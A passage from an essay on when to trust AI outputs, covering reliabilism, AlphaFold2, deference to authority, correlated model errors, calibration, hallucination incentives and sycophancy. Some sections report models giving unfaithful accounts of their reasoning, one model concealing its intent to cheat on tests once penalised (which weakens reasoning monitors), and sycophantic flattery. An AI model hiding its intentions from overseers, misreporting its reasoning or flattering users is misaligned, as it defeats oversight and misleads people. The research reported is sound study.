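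Buijsman proposes measuring a program's reliability on cases that resemble the one at hand in both their input and the content of the answer. For a photograph of a Black woman, the relevant record is the program's performance on similar faces. If the program reports a hammer, we should look at how it does on hammers, including the times it reports one and the times it misses one. The program must also be reliable on these cases for a good reason, such as having trained on many of them, and not by luck.

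This is the best reply available, and it explains why a single accuracy figure is poor support for trust. But it doesn't settle how similar the cases must be. Buijsman wants a range of cases that is reasonably large but not too large, and he has no formula for choosing it. If the range is so narrow that it contains only the present case, reliability can only be 0% or 100%, which makes the idea useless. People may also misjudge which cases are similar for a program. Changing a few pixels in a picture can make a program give a completely different answer, even though the picture looks identical to a person. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer ten questions about employment law correctly might assume that an eleventh is similar, although it concerns a country whose laws the chatbot gets wrong.

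### Could it easily have been wrong?

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that people can't gain knowledge by trusting systems such as chatbots, even if those systems have a very high success rate. He accepts that they are generally reliable but objects that they are unsafe, meaning that a correct answer could easily have been wrong.

Someone who reflects on the odds can be almost certain that her lottery ticket has lost, and she will nearly always be right. Pritchard says she still doesn't know it, because her belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. On his account, she does know once she reads the result in a respected newspaper, because the newspaper takes care to print results correctly and so could not easily have misled her. This holds even if the chance of a misprint is higher than the one-in-fifty-million chance that her ticket won.

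Chatbots sometimes invent facts and even the sources for them, which developers call hallucination. Pritchard takes this as a sign that chatbots are indifferent to truth. They produce answers that look like an expert's, and these are usually but not always true, so even a right answer could easily have been wrong. He accepts that someone who checks an answer against independent evidence can come to know that it is true. He objects to believing an answer only because the chatbot gave it, which is close to what using a chatbot as an oracle means.

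Whether a generative AI's answer could easily have been wrong depends on the question, but Pritchard treats generative AI as one source with one level of safety. A model may often invent references on an obscure topic yet name the capital of France correctly however someone words the question. Buijsman notes that his proposal resembles the safety condition, since both depend on nearby cases. If testing shows that a system gives correct answers throughout a range of similar questions, its next answer in that range may be safe. The user would still need to know that her question falls within the range.

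It is also doubtful that people need safety, in addition to a low error rate, when they decide what to do. Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump, and says that nobody should trust it. He is right, but a 1% chance of death is reason enough. He points out that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that a failure could not easily happen. But a reserve also makes failure much less likely. If each parachute fails independently once in 100 jumps, both fail once in 10,000. Pritchard also says we would be appalled if someone tore up our lottery ticket just because it had probably lost. But checking the result takes almost no effort and the prize is enormous, so the expected loss already explains why tearing it up would be foolish.

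So even if Pritchard is right about knowledge, it doesn't follow that acting on a chatbot's answer is unreasonable. To decide whether to act on it, a person needs to know how often the system is wrong on questions like hers, how bad a mistake would be, and how hard the answer would be to check.

### Decisions that people can challenge

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of when to believe an output, and say that demands for explanation are probably misplaced for that purpose. They object to relying on reliabilism when a decision seriously affects someone's life, because that person needs moral as well as epistemic justification. The person must be able to challenge the decision and hold somebody responsible for it.

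Smart and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who gets a longer sentence partly because of a risk score. The model may correctly predict the rate of rearrest among 10,000 people with similar records, but it can't show why this particular man would be rearrested. He can't argue with the model, and it has no way to take into account any mitigating circumstances he offers. They conclude that organisations need a moral "wrapper", a set of human procedures around the model that allow people to contest its outputs and make someone answerable for them.

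A defender of reliabilism can accept all of this, because reliabilism is a theory about belief, not about what an organisation may do to someone. A wrapper also doesn't require anyone to follow the model's calculations. An appeal panel can correct a wrong conviction date and run the model again. It can also hear new evidence and set the score aside, if it has the authority and the time. The Dutch parents whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for welfare fraud could not correct the data held about them, and access to those data would have helped them more than a diagram of the algorithm.

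Opacity still limits what people can challenge. A prisoner may believe that the model gave his teenage arrests far too much weight. If nobody can tell from the model how much weight they had, the panel can only change the arrest record entered into it, see how the score changes, and infer the weight from that. When a long prison sentence is at stake, this is a good reason to prefer a formula simple enough to read, especially as simple formulas have sometimes predicted reoffending about as well as complicated ones.

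### Trust between scientists

Accountability matters within science too. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the fact that modern research depends on teams in which nobody can check everything. A biologist may lack the training to evaluate a colleague's statistics at all. Many philosophers think this dependence is acceptable only if scientists trust each other and do not merely rely on each other.

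People can rely on a machine, or on a dishonest accountant whose boss audits his work. Trusting someone, in the stronger sense, means expecting them to take responsibility for doing the job properly. If they fail, they have betrayed that trust, whereas a broken thermometer is only a disappointment. Pritchard draws the same distinction, and argues that chatbots cannot be trusted in this stronger sense, because a trustworthy informant must believe what it tells people.

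Instruments used to fit this picture. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust its designers, who do. Koskinen argues that AI breaks this chain of trust. If a system is essentially opaque, nobody fully understands how it works, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it or for any value judgements built into its results, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cases. She thinks computational reliabilism describes well what scientists do with such systems, but can't restore the chain because it ignores responsibility.

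Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists rely on it although nobody can say everything it learned in training. Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires that the system be reliable, not that scientists trust someone who understands it. Scientists do have to trust the researchers who tested it, so their reliance depends on whether those researchers are trustworthy and have convincingly established its reliability for the context in question.

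Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain, but they had good evidence that it did. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when humans do all the work. If responsibility required full understanding, a company could escape it by building a system that nobody understands.

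Ortmann's reply seems to work for AlphaFold2, but largely because that program was unusually easy to check. Since 1994, researchers have held a regular contest called CASP, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have determined, or are about to determine, but not yet published, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. AlphaFold2's median score in the 2020 contest was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly comparable to an experimental result. The program learned from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the 1970s, and researchers can keep testing it against new ones.

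AlphaFold2 also gives each part of a predicted shape a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which researchers can compare with the accuracy they later observe. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin report that a gap remains between predicted and observed quality. In the CASP contest after AlphaFold2's success, the program's confidence varied between models of protein complexes that were about equally good. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) reports that predictions for proteins from animals, plants and fungi often contain long stretches with low scores. It divides these stretches into three kinds, including "near-predictive" and "barbed wire", so a low score can mean different things.

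Laboratories will never test most of AlphaFold2's predictions individually. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins, and only a tiny fraction of their structures have been determined in a laboratory. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) frames the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as such knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third. Someone who thinks that testing is enough could reject the second instead. Either way, confidence in a prediction about an untested protein rests on the protein's resemblance to tested ones, so Buijsman's question about similarity applies here too.

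Few systems are this easy to check. AI forecasters come fairly close, because events settle the questions and nobody knows the answers beforehand. The first Epic sepsis program had no comparable public contest, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it when independent researchers tested it. A bail program can't be checked on the defendants whom judges keep in jail. When a chatbot advises someone to leave her job, there are no recorded right answers to compare its advice with, and nobody has tested its advice on many people in her position. Ortmann's conditions aren't met in that case, whether or not the advice is good.

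### Does the system's own explanation help?

The person with the job question can ask the system for its reasons, which a biologist can't do with AlphaFold2. But a language model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not show how the model really reached its answer. Tools like LIME, which build a second model to explain the first, have the same problem. Koskinen points out that if the original program remains opaque, nobody can guarantee that the second model shows how the original reached its conclusion.

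In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a clear example of a model giving an inaccurate account of how it had reached a correct answer. They traced the internal activity of one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to at school.

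Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text often contributes to the answer. To test whether it includes everything that matters, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ in their successors.

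Developers nonetheless find this text useful for catching misbehaviour. A model that writes that it will cheat on a test gives its developers good reason to look closer, even if many other cheats go unmentioned. But training can make the text useless for this purpose. In another experiment from 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but learned not to write about its intention. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly called monitoring written reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity. They urged developers to measure how well it works and to take care that new training methods don't undermine it. In December, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's reasoning was considerably more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers.

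An explanation can help someone check whether an answer is true, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. A reader who checks every line of a proof doesn't need to know how its author found it. If a chatbot tells a woman who is thinking of leaving her job that she must give a month's notice, and cites a clause in her contract, she can read the clause. If it tells her that she would probably be happier elsewhere because she sounds burnt out, she can consider whether that description fits. But the claim that she would be happier in another job is a prediction, and the explanation doesn't show how often such predictions come true.

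## Should the system's answer replace one's own judgement or be weighed with it?

Suppose someone disagrees with a system's answer but knows that the system is right more often than she is on similar questions. She could replace her view with the system's answer, or she could treat that answer as one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one. Philosophers have debated this choice for human experts, and some now apply the debate to AI.

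Preemption means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing mainly about political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski explains that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons rather than being added to them. The person still remembers those reasons but no longer uses them to settle the question. She is entitled to do this if she has carefully judged that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. Preemption therefore differs from careless oracle use because it requires her to judge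 the source.

### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument starts from a range of cases in which a person makes more mistakes than the authority. Suppose she makes up her own mind in each case and, when the authority disagrees, gives its answer some extra weight. Sometimes this changes her mind, and in those cases she makes mistakes only as often as the authority does. In the other cases she keeps her own view and makes mistakes at her own, higher rate. Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information, and concludes that she can match the authority only by letting its judgement replace hers every time.

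Zagzebski supports this with an experiment on guessing. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green about as often as it appears, so they are right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) replies that a person could follow the authority every time and still be weighing evidence, if the authority's word outweighed all their other evidence. She also denies that always following the authority gives the best record, because someone who followed it except when they knew it was wrong would do better.

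Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She says the patient should trust her belief that the dose is too high more than her belief that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor no longer counts as an authority for her. Lackey objects that the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows, which preemption was supposed to rule out. A defender of preemption could answer that the patient uses her knowledge to decide whether the doctor is still an authority, and defers only after deciding. This reply is consistent, but it requires her to check each answer before deferring to it.

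### Can a machine be an epistemic authority?

On the fullest definition that Jäger discusses in *Epistemic Authority* (2022), someone is an epistemic authority for a person on a subject if she correctly believes that he is able and willing to help her reach her goals, such as finding the truth, because he is in a substantially better position than she is. Someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally qualify as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority in this sense depends on who is asking, so a chatbot might be an authority on notice periods for someone who has never read an employment contract, but not for an employment lawyer.

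The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that philosophers should revise the standard view of authority to include large language models. Zagzebski's account may already include them. She allows that an authority can be an object or even a strategy, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) rejects Hauswald's proposal, arguing that language models don't know anything and that nobody can hold them accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues more generally that accurate predictions don't give an AI system genuine expertise, and rejects the idea that people would be obliged to rely on it.

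A source doesn't seem to need knowledge to be useful. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in human evolution but reliably teaches it as biologists understand it. Her pupils can learn the truth from her although she doesn't know it. Accountability matters when a decision harms someone, but a system's lack of it doesn't make a particular answer less likely to be true. Mizrahi may be right that "authority" is the wrong word for a machine, but a user still has to decide how much weight to give a reliable machine's answers.

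### Lange's alternative to preemption

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities but argues that people should not let these systems' answers replace their own judgement. He takes three objections to such replacement from the debate about human experts and argues that they are stronger for AI.

One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference, although authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named a different height and route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński followed the advice without knowing whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Lange worries that people will be even less likely to ask what a machine with an excellent record has considered.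 They may assume that it has taken everything into account, including facts that nobody gave it.

Lange also borrows Lackey's objection about closed communities. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and under preemption she should then believe them. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities on any definition that requires authorities to actually be better placed, though he admits this doesn't help people choose the right ones. Lange thinks AI can make this kind of entrenchment harder to escape, because algorithms also influence what people see and AI systems don't show the hesitation or muddled reasoning that can expose a bad human expert.

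The remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up good reasons, and an opaque system may offer none in return. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with an unexplained one may be right more often but understand less about her patient. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, not to abandon those reasons. This objection is about understanding, so it has less force when someone only needs a correct answer.

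Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which a system's answer is a strong reason that the user adds to her own. In applying this view, she should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds. When none of them applies, she follows the system, much as Zagzebski would recommend. Lange's rule is therefore closer to preemption than his definition suggests, and how well it works depends heavily on whether an ordinary user could tell when the grounds apply.

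A user should not defer to a system by default if her question is outside the domain in which someone has validated it. A nurse can ask which patients the hospital tested its risk score on. A chatbot has no such defined domain and will answer a question about an obscure foreign law as readily as one about a common illness. Its user can look for a test of the chatbot on questions like hers. If she can't find one, she has no grounds for assuming the chatbot has been validated for her question, which would rule out default deference on most personal questions.

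Signs of bias or repeated error are another reason to doubt a system's answer, but one person rarely sees enough cases to notice them. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 35% chance that ten answers in a row will all be correct. Bias against a group is even harder to see from a single case. No patient could have found the racial disparities in the health-cost algorithm by looking at her own score. Users mostly have to depend on published audits, though they can catch some errors themselves. Jäger cites the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that laypeople can look for logical mistakes and for conflicts with what other fields have established. For example, if a chatbot gives two different notice periods when a user rewords her question, at least one is wrong.

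It is also unclear whether a user should defer to a system when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it. The user may not know whether the other source is as reliable. A radiologist's objection to a scan-reading program should count heavily if her record on such scans is about as good as the program's, but patients can seldom look up that record. If users instead treated every friend's opinion as equally reliable, they would almost never defer to the system.

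Finally, the user may have evidence that the system probably didn't consider, as in Meehl's case of the professor with the broken leg. This is often the easiest ground to recognise with a chatbot, because she knows what she told it. With a predictive model, she would need a list of its inputs. Lange suggests that she either give the system the missing fact and ask again, or weigh the fact against its answer herself. Asking again is often better where the system can take the new fact into account, because formulas tend to combine facts better than experts do.

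Lange concludes that few current systems meet his conditions for being an authority, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect problems. He thinks some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

### When the user and the system disagree

Some arithmetic helps to show how much a less reliable user's opinion is worth. Take yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. The system is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. Assume that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong on questions that she gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are:

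| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of them, or about 79%. They agree on 66 and are right on 63 of those, or about 95%.

Much of this supports Raz. The user should side with the system whenever they disagree, which gives her 90 correct answers, compared with 80 if she sided with it in a random half of the disagreements. Raz understates his case by saying that her rate of mistakes stays the same where she contradicts the authority. She is normally wrong 30% of the time, but she is wrong 79% of the time when she contradicts this system, because its disagreement is evidence that she is wrong.

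Her own view is still useful, though. If she ignored it, she would be 90% confident in every answer. If she takes it into account, she can be 95% confident in the system's answer when they agree, but only 79% confident when they disagree. Suppose a mistake would be so serious that she should act only if she is at least 85% sure. She should then act when she and the system agree, and investigate further when they don't. If she relied on the system alone, she would act every time.

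The balance changes when she has unusually good evidence. If the system is right with probability s and the user with probability u, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is

s(1 − u) / [s(1 − u) + u(1 − s)].

With s at 0.9 and u at 0.95, this is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%. She should now keep her own answer, which Lackey's exceptions and Lange's rule about new evidence would both allow. Following her own judgement in 100 cases like this would give her 95 correct answers instead of 90.

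But she has to know which cases these are. Over 100 cases where she feels 95% sure, following her own judgement instead of the system's gives her five more correct answers if her evidence really is that good, but 20 fewer (70 instead of 90) if it is no better than usual. Overruling the system gives her more correct answers overall only if her confidence is justified in more than four-fifths of such cases. Research on experts and formulas suggests that people are too quick to treat a case as an exception. Someone who has never compared her confidence with her results would probably do better to follow the system every time, even though weighing the evidence would be better in principle.

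The assumption of independent errors matters too. Some questions mislead almost everyone, including the people whose writing a language model learned from. Suppose the user misses eight of the ten questions the system misses, instead of three. She and the system now agree on 76 questions and are right on 68 of them, or 89%. When they disagree, the system is right 92% of the time, so her agreement no longer gives her any extra reason to believe its answer.

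### What a second model's agreement is worth

Someone who is unsure about a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 questions and both are wrong on one, so when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. If they share half of their errors, both are right on 85 and both are wrong on five, so an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they share all their errors, that figure is 90%, the same as for one chatbot alone.

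Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often models make the same mistakes. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. In the 71-model collection, where each question had three wrong options, the pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the 349-model collection, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

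Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Two leading chatbots from rival companies may therefore be less independent than they seem. However, some questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case good models would have agreed on the right answer and been marked wrong.

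Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another's answers. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. When a person asks a second chatbot to check the first one's answer, the second may accept a mistake for the same reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a user wouldn't know which one to believe. She might not know which model was best overall either, so a vote could still be better than picking a model at random.

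*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of quantities instead of multiple-choice answers. Across 15 small models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme questions. Removing the 5.5% of reference answers flagged as possibly wrong made little difference. Repeated answers from the same model varied independently around that model's own average, so asking one chatbot the same question many times can average out this variation but not any consistent error.

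Correlated errors reduce the benefit of consulting more AI models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies a standard formula in which n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.65, 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, and adding more could never raise that above 1.54. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for majority votes, using a mathematical model in which a shared factor makes all the systems more likely to fail on the same questions. Some errors then remain however many systems vote. If each system is right 90% of the time and the hidden scores that determine whether they err have a correlation of 0.5, the remaining error rate is about 3.5%.

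Combining different models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which doing so made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the errors were independent.

A second chatbot is more useful when it disagrees. If two equally reliable systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right, however many errors they share on other questions. In the example where they share half of their errors, disagreement lowers the user's confidence in the first answer from 90% to 50%, while agreement raises it only to 94%. To confirm an answer, she needs a source that is unlikely to contain the same mistakes, which for her notice period would be her employment contract.

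## Does the system signal when it may be wrong, and is it aiming at the truth?

Few people will check every chatbot answer against an independent source, such as an employment contract. They could check far fewer answers if the chatbot's confidence showed which ones were doubtful. A system that is right 90% of the time is much more useful if most of its errors come with a warning than if it sounds equally sure of everything.

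A user can ask a language model how sure it is, and most models will give a percentage. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often their own answers are right. The percentages may still be informative, and researchers can check by comparing them with how often the answers are correct.

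### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law-school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

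Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people. It arises when confidence falls too little as questions get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 55% on hard ones, while its stated confidence falls only from 90% to 80%. The model then understates its accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy questions and overstates it by 25 points on hard ones, where users most need a warning.

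One question set works much like Halley's table. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across all four ranges, models that write out long reasoning before they answer had an average confidence much closer to their average chance of being right (53.5% against 54.2%) than the other models did (66.5% against 52.8%).

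Newer models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and claims 25% confidence can expect to score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. So a user who trusts one model's confidence can't assume that a smaller version's confidence is as reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models commonly give near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

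ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, because the two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

AI systems can be extremely overconfident on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. For the other 87, the model put its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved nine (10.3%). Because the model chose the problems itself, it probably picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated,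 so the gap might be smaller if someone else chose them.

The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but would be wrong to expect success on any particular one. Similarly, someone with time to check only ten of a chatbot's answers could choose the ten with the lowest stated confidence, even if she doesn't believe the percentages.

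### Why models guess

A model that is unsure could abstain, meaning it declines to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead because of how developers train and test them.

Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true, provided the model's probabilities roughly match the text. Such errors are not inevitable in every system,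 since a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent a birthday.

Later training could teach a model to reply like that, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to keep the one that guesses.

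In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way of reducing errors. They asked a model each question twice, had the same model judge whether its two answers agreed, and counted any disagreement as an abstention. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report for 4,326 short factual questions.

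| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for all four models. For GPT-5, it removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. But it would lower every model's score in a ranking by accuracy.

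Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero only when c, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. On average, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

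When the researchers gave the four models scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all of them abstained more often but still answered too many questions. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, so refusing every question would have earned a higher score. These results suggest that better scoring needs to be combined with better calibration.

Kalai and colleagues didn't retrain these models under different scoring rules, so their evidence that tests cause the guessing is indirect. Experiments on smaller models support the claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B originally answered almost every question in one factual set, and 22% of its answers were correct. After training that rewarded admitting uncertainty as highly as a correct answer, it abstained on 55% of the questions and answered 40% of the rest correctly. Per 100 questions,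 its correct answers fell from about 22 to 18, and its wrong answers fell from about 78 to 27.

Under that reward alone, a model could get full marks by never answering, so developers need to balance abstaining against answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The right balance depends on the use. A 75% confidence threshold may be fine for a pub quiz but reckless for a drug dose, and users rarely tell a chatbot which threshold they want.

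### Conformal prediction

Developers can also measure uncertainty from outside a model. Conformal prediction turns the model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer.

A program might assign a probability to each of ten skin conditions based on a photograph. A clinic runs it on 99 photographs that were not used to train it and whose diagnoses the clinic knows. For each photograph, the clinic calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the correct diagnosis. The 90th smallest score is 0.85. For a new patient, the clinic then lists every condition whose error score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every condition with a probability of at least 15%. The list might contain one condition for a clear photograph and four for a blurred one.

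If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the original scores, in which case her list contains the true diagnosis. In general, with n known cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the clinic uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor program will produce long lists.

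However, the 90% is an average over patients, so it can hide differences between groups, just as an overall accuracy figure can. The lists might contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with light skin but only 70% of those with dark skin. The 90% is also an average over lists of every length, so a list with only one condition may be right less than 90% of the time.

The clinic can fix the first problem by setting a separate threshold for each group, if it has enough cases from each, but it can't do this for every individual. Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021) that, without further assumptions, no method can promise the same coverage for every kind of case and still give usefully small sets.

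Researchers have adapted conformal methods to decide when a language model should abstain. To use them, a developer needs questions that come from the same source as the user's and have known answers. A developer could collect such questions about notice periods, but not about whether a particular person would be happier in another job.

### Training on approval

A system can also mislead people because its training rewards something other than true answers. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for the reward model is

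P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Suppose that when a user is mistaken, people prefer the reply that agrees with her 55% of the time and the reply that corrects her 45% of the time. The agreeable reply then scores about 0.2 higher. If training did nothing except raise the score, the chatbot would learn to agree every time, not 55% of the time. Developers limit how far this training can change a model, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

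Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Approval can also distort how confident a model sounds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people comparing replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference.

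In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

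*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and others, compared 11 models with people who gave advice. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in the paper's experiments rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. A company that trains its chatbot on user satisfaction, or measures success by how many users return, may therefore reward flattery without intending to.

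### What happens when a user disagrees

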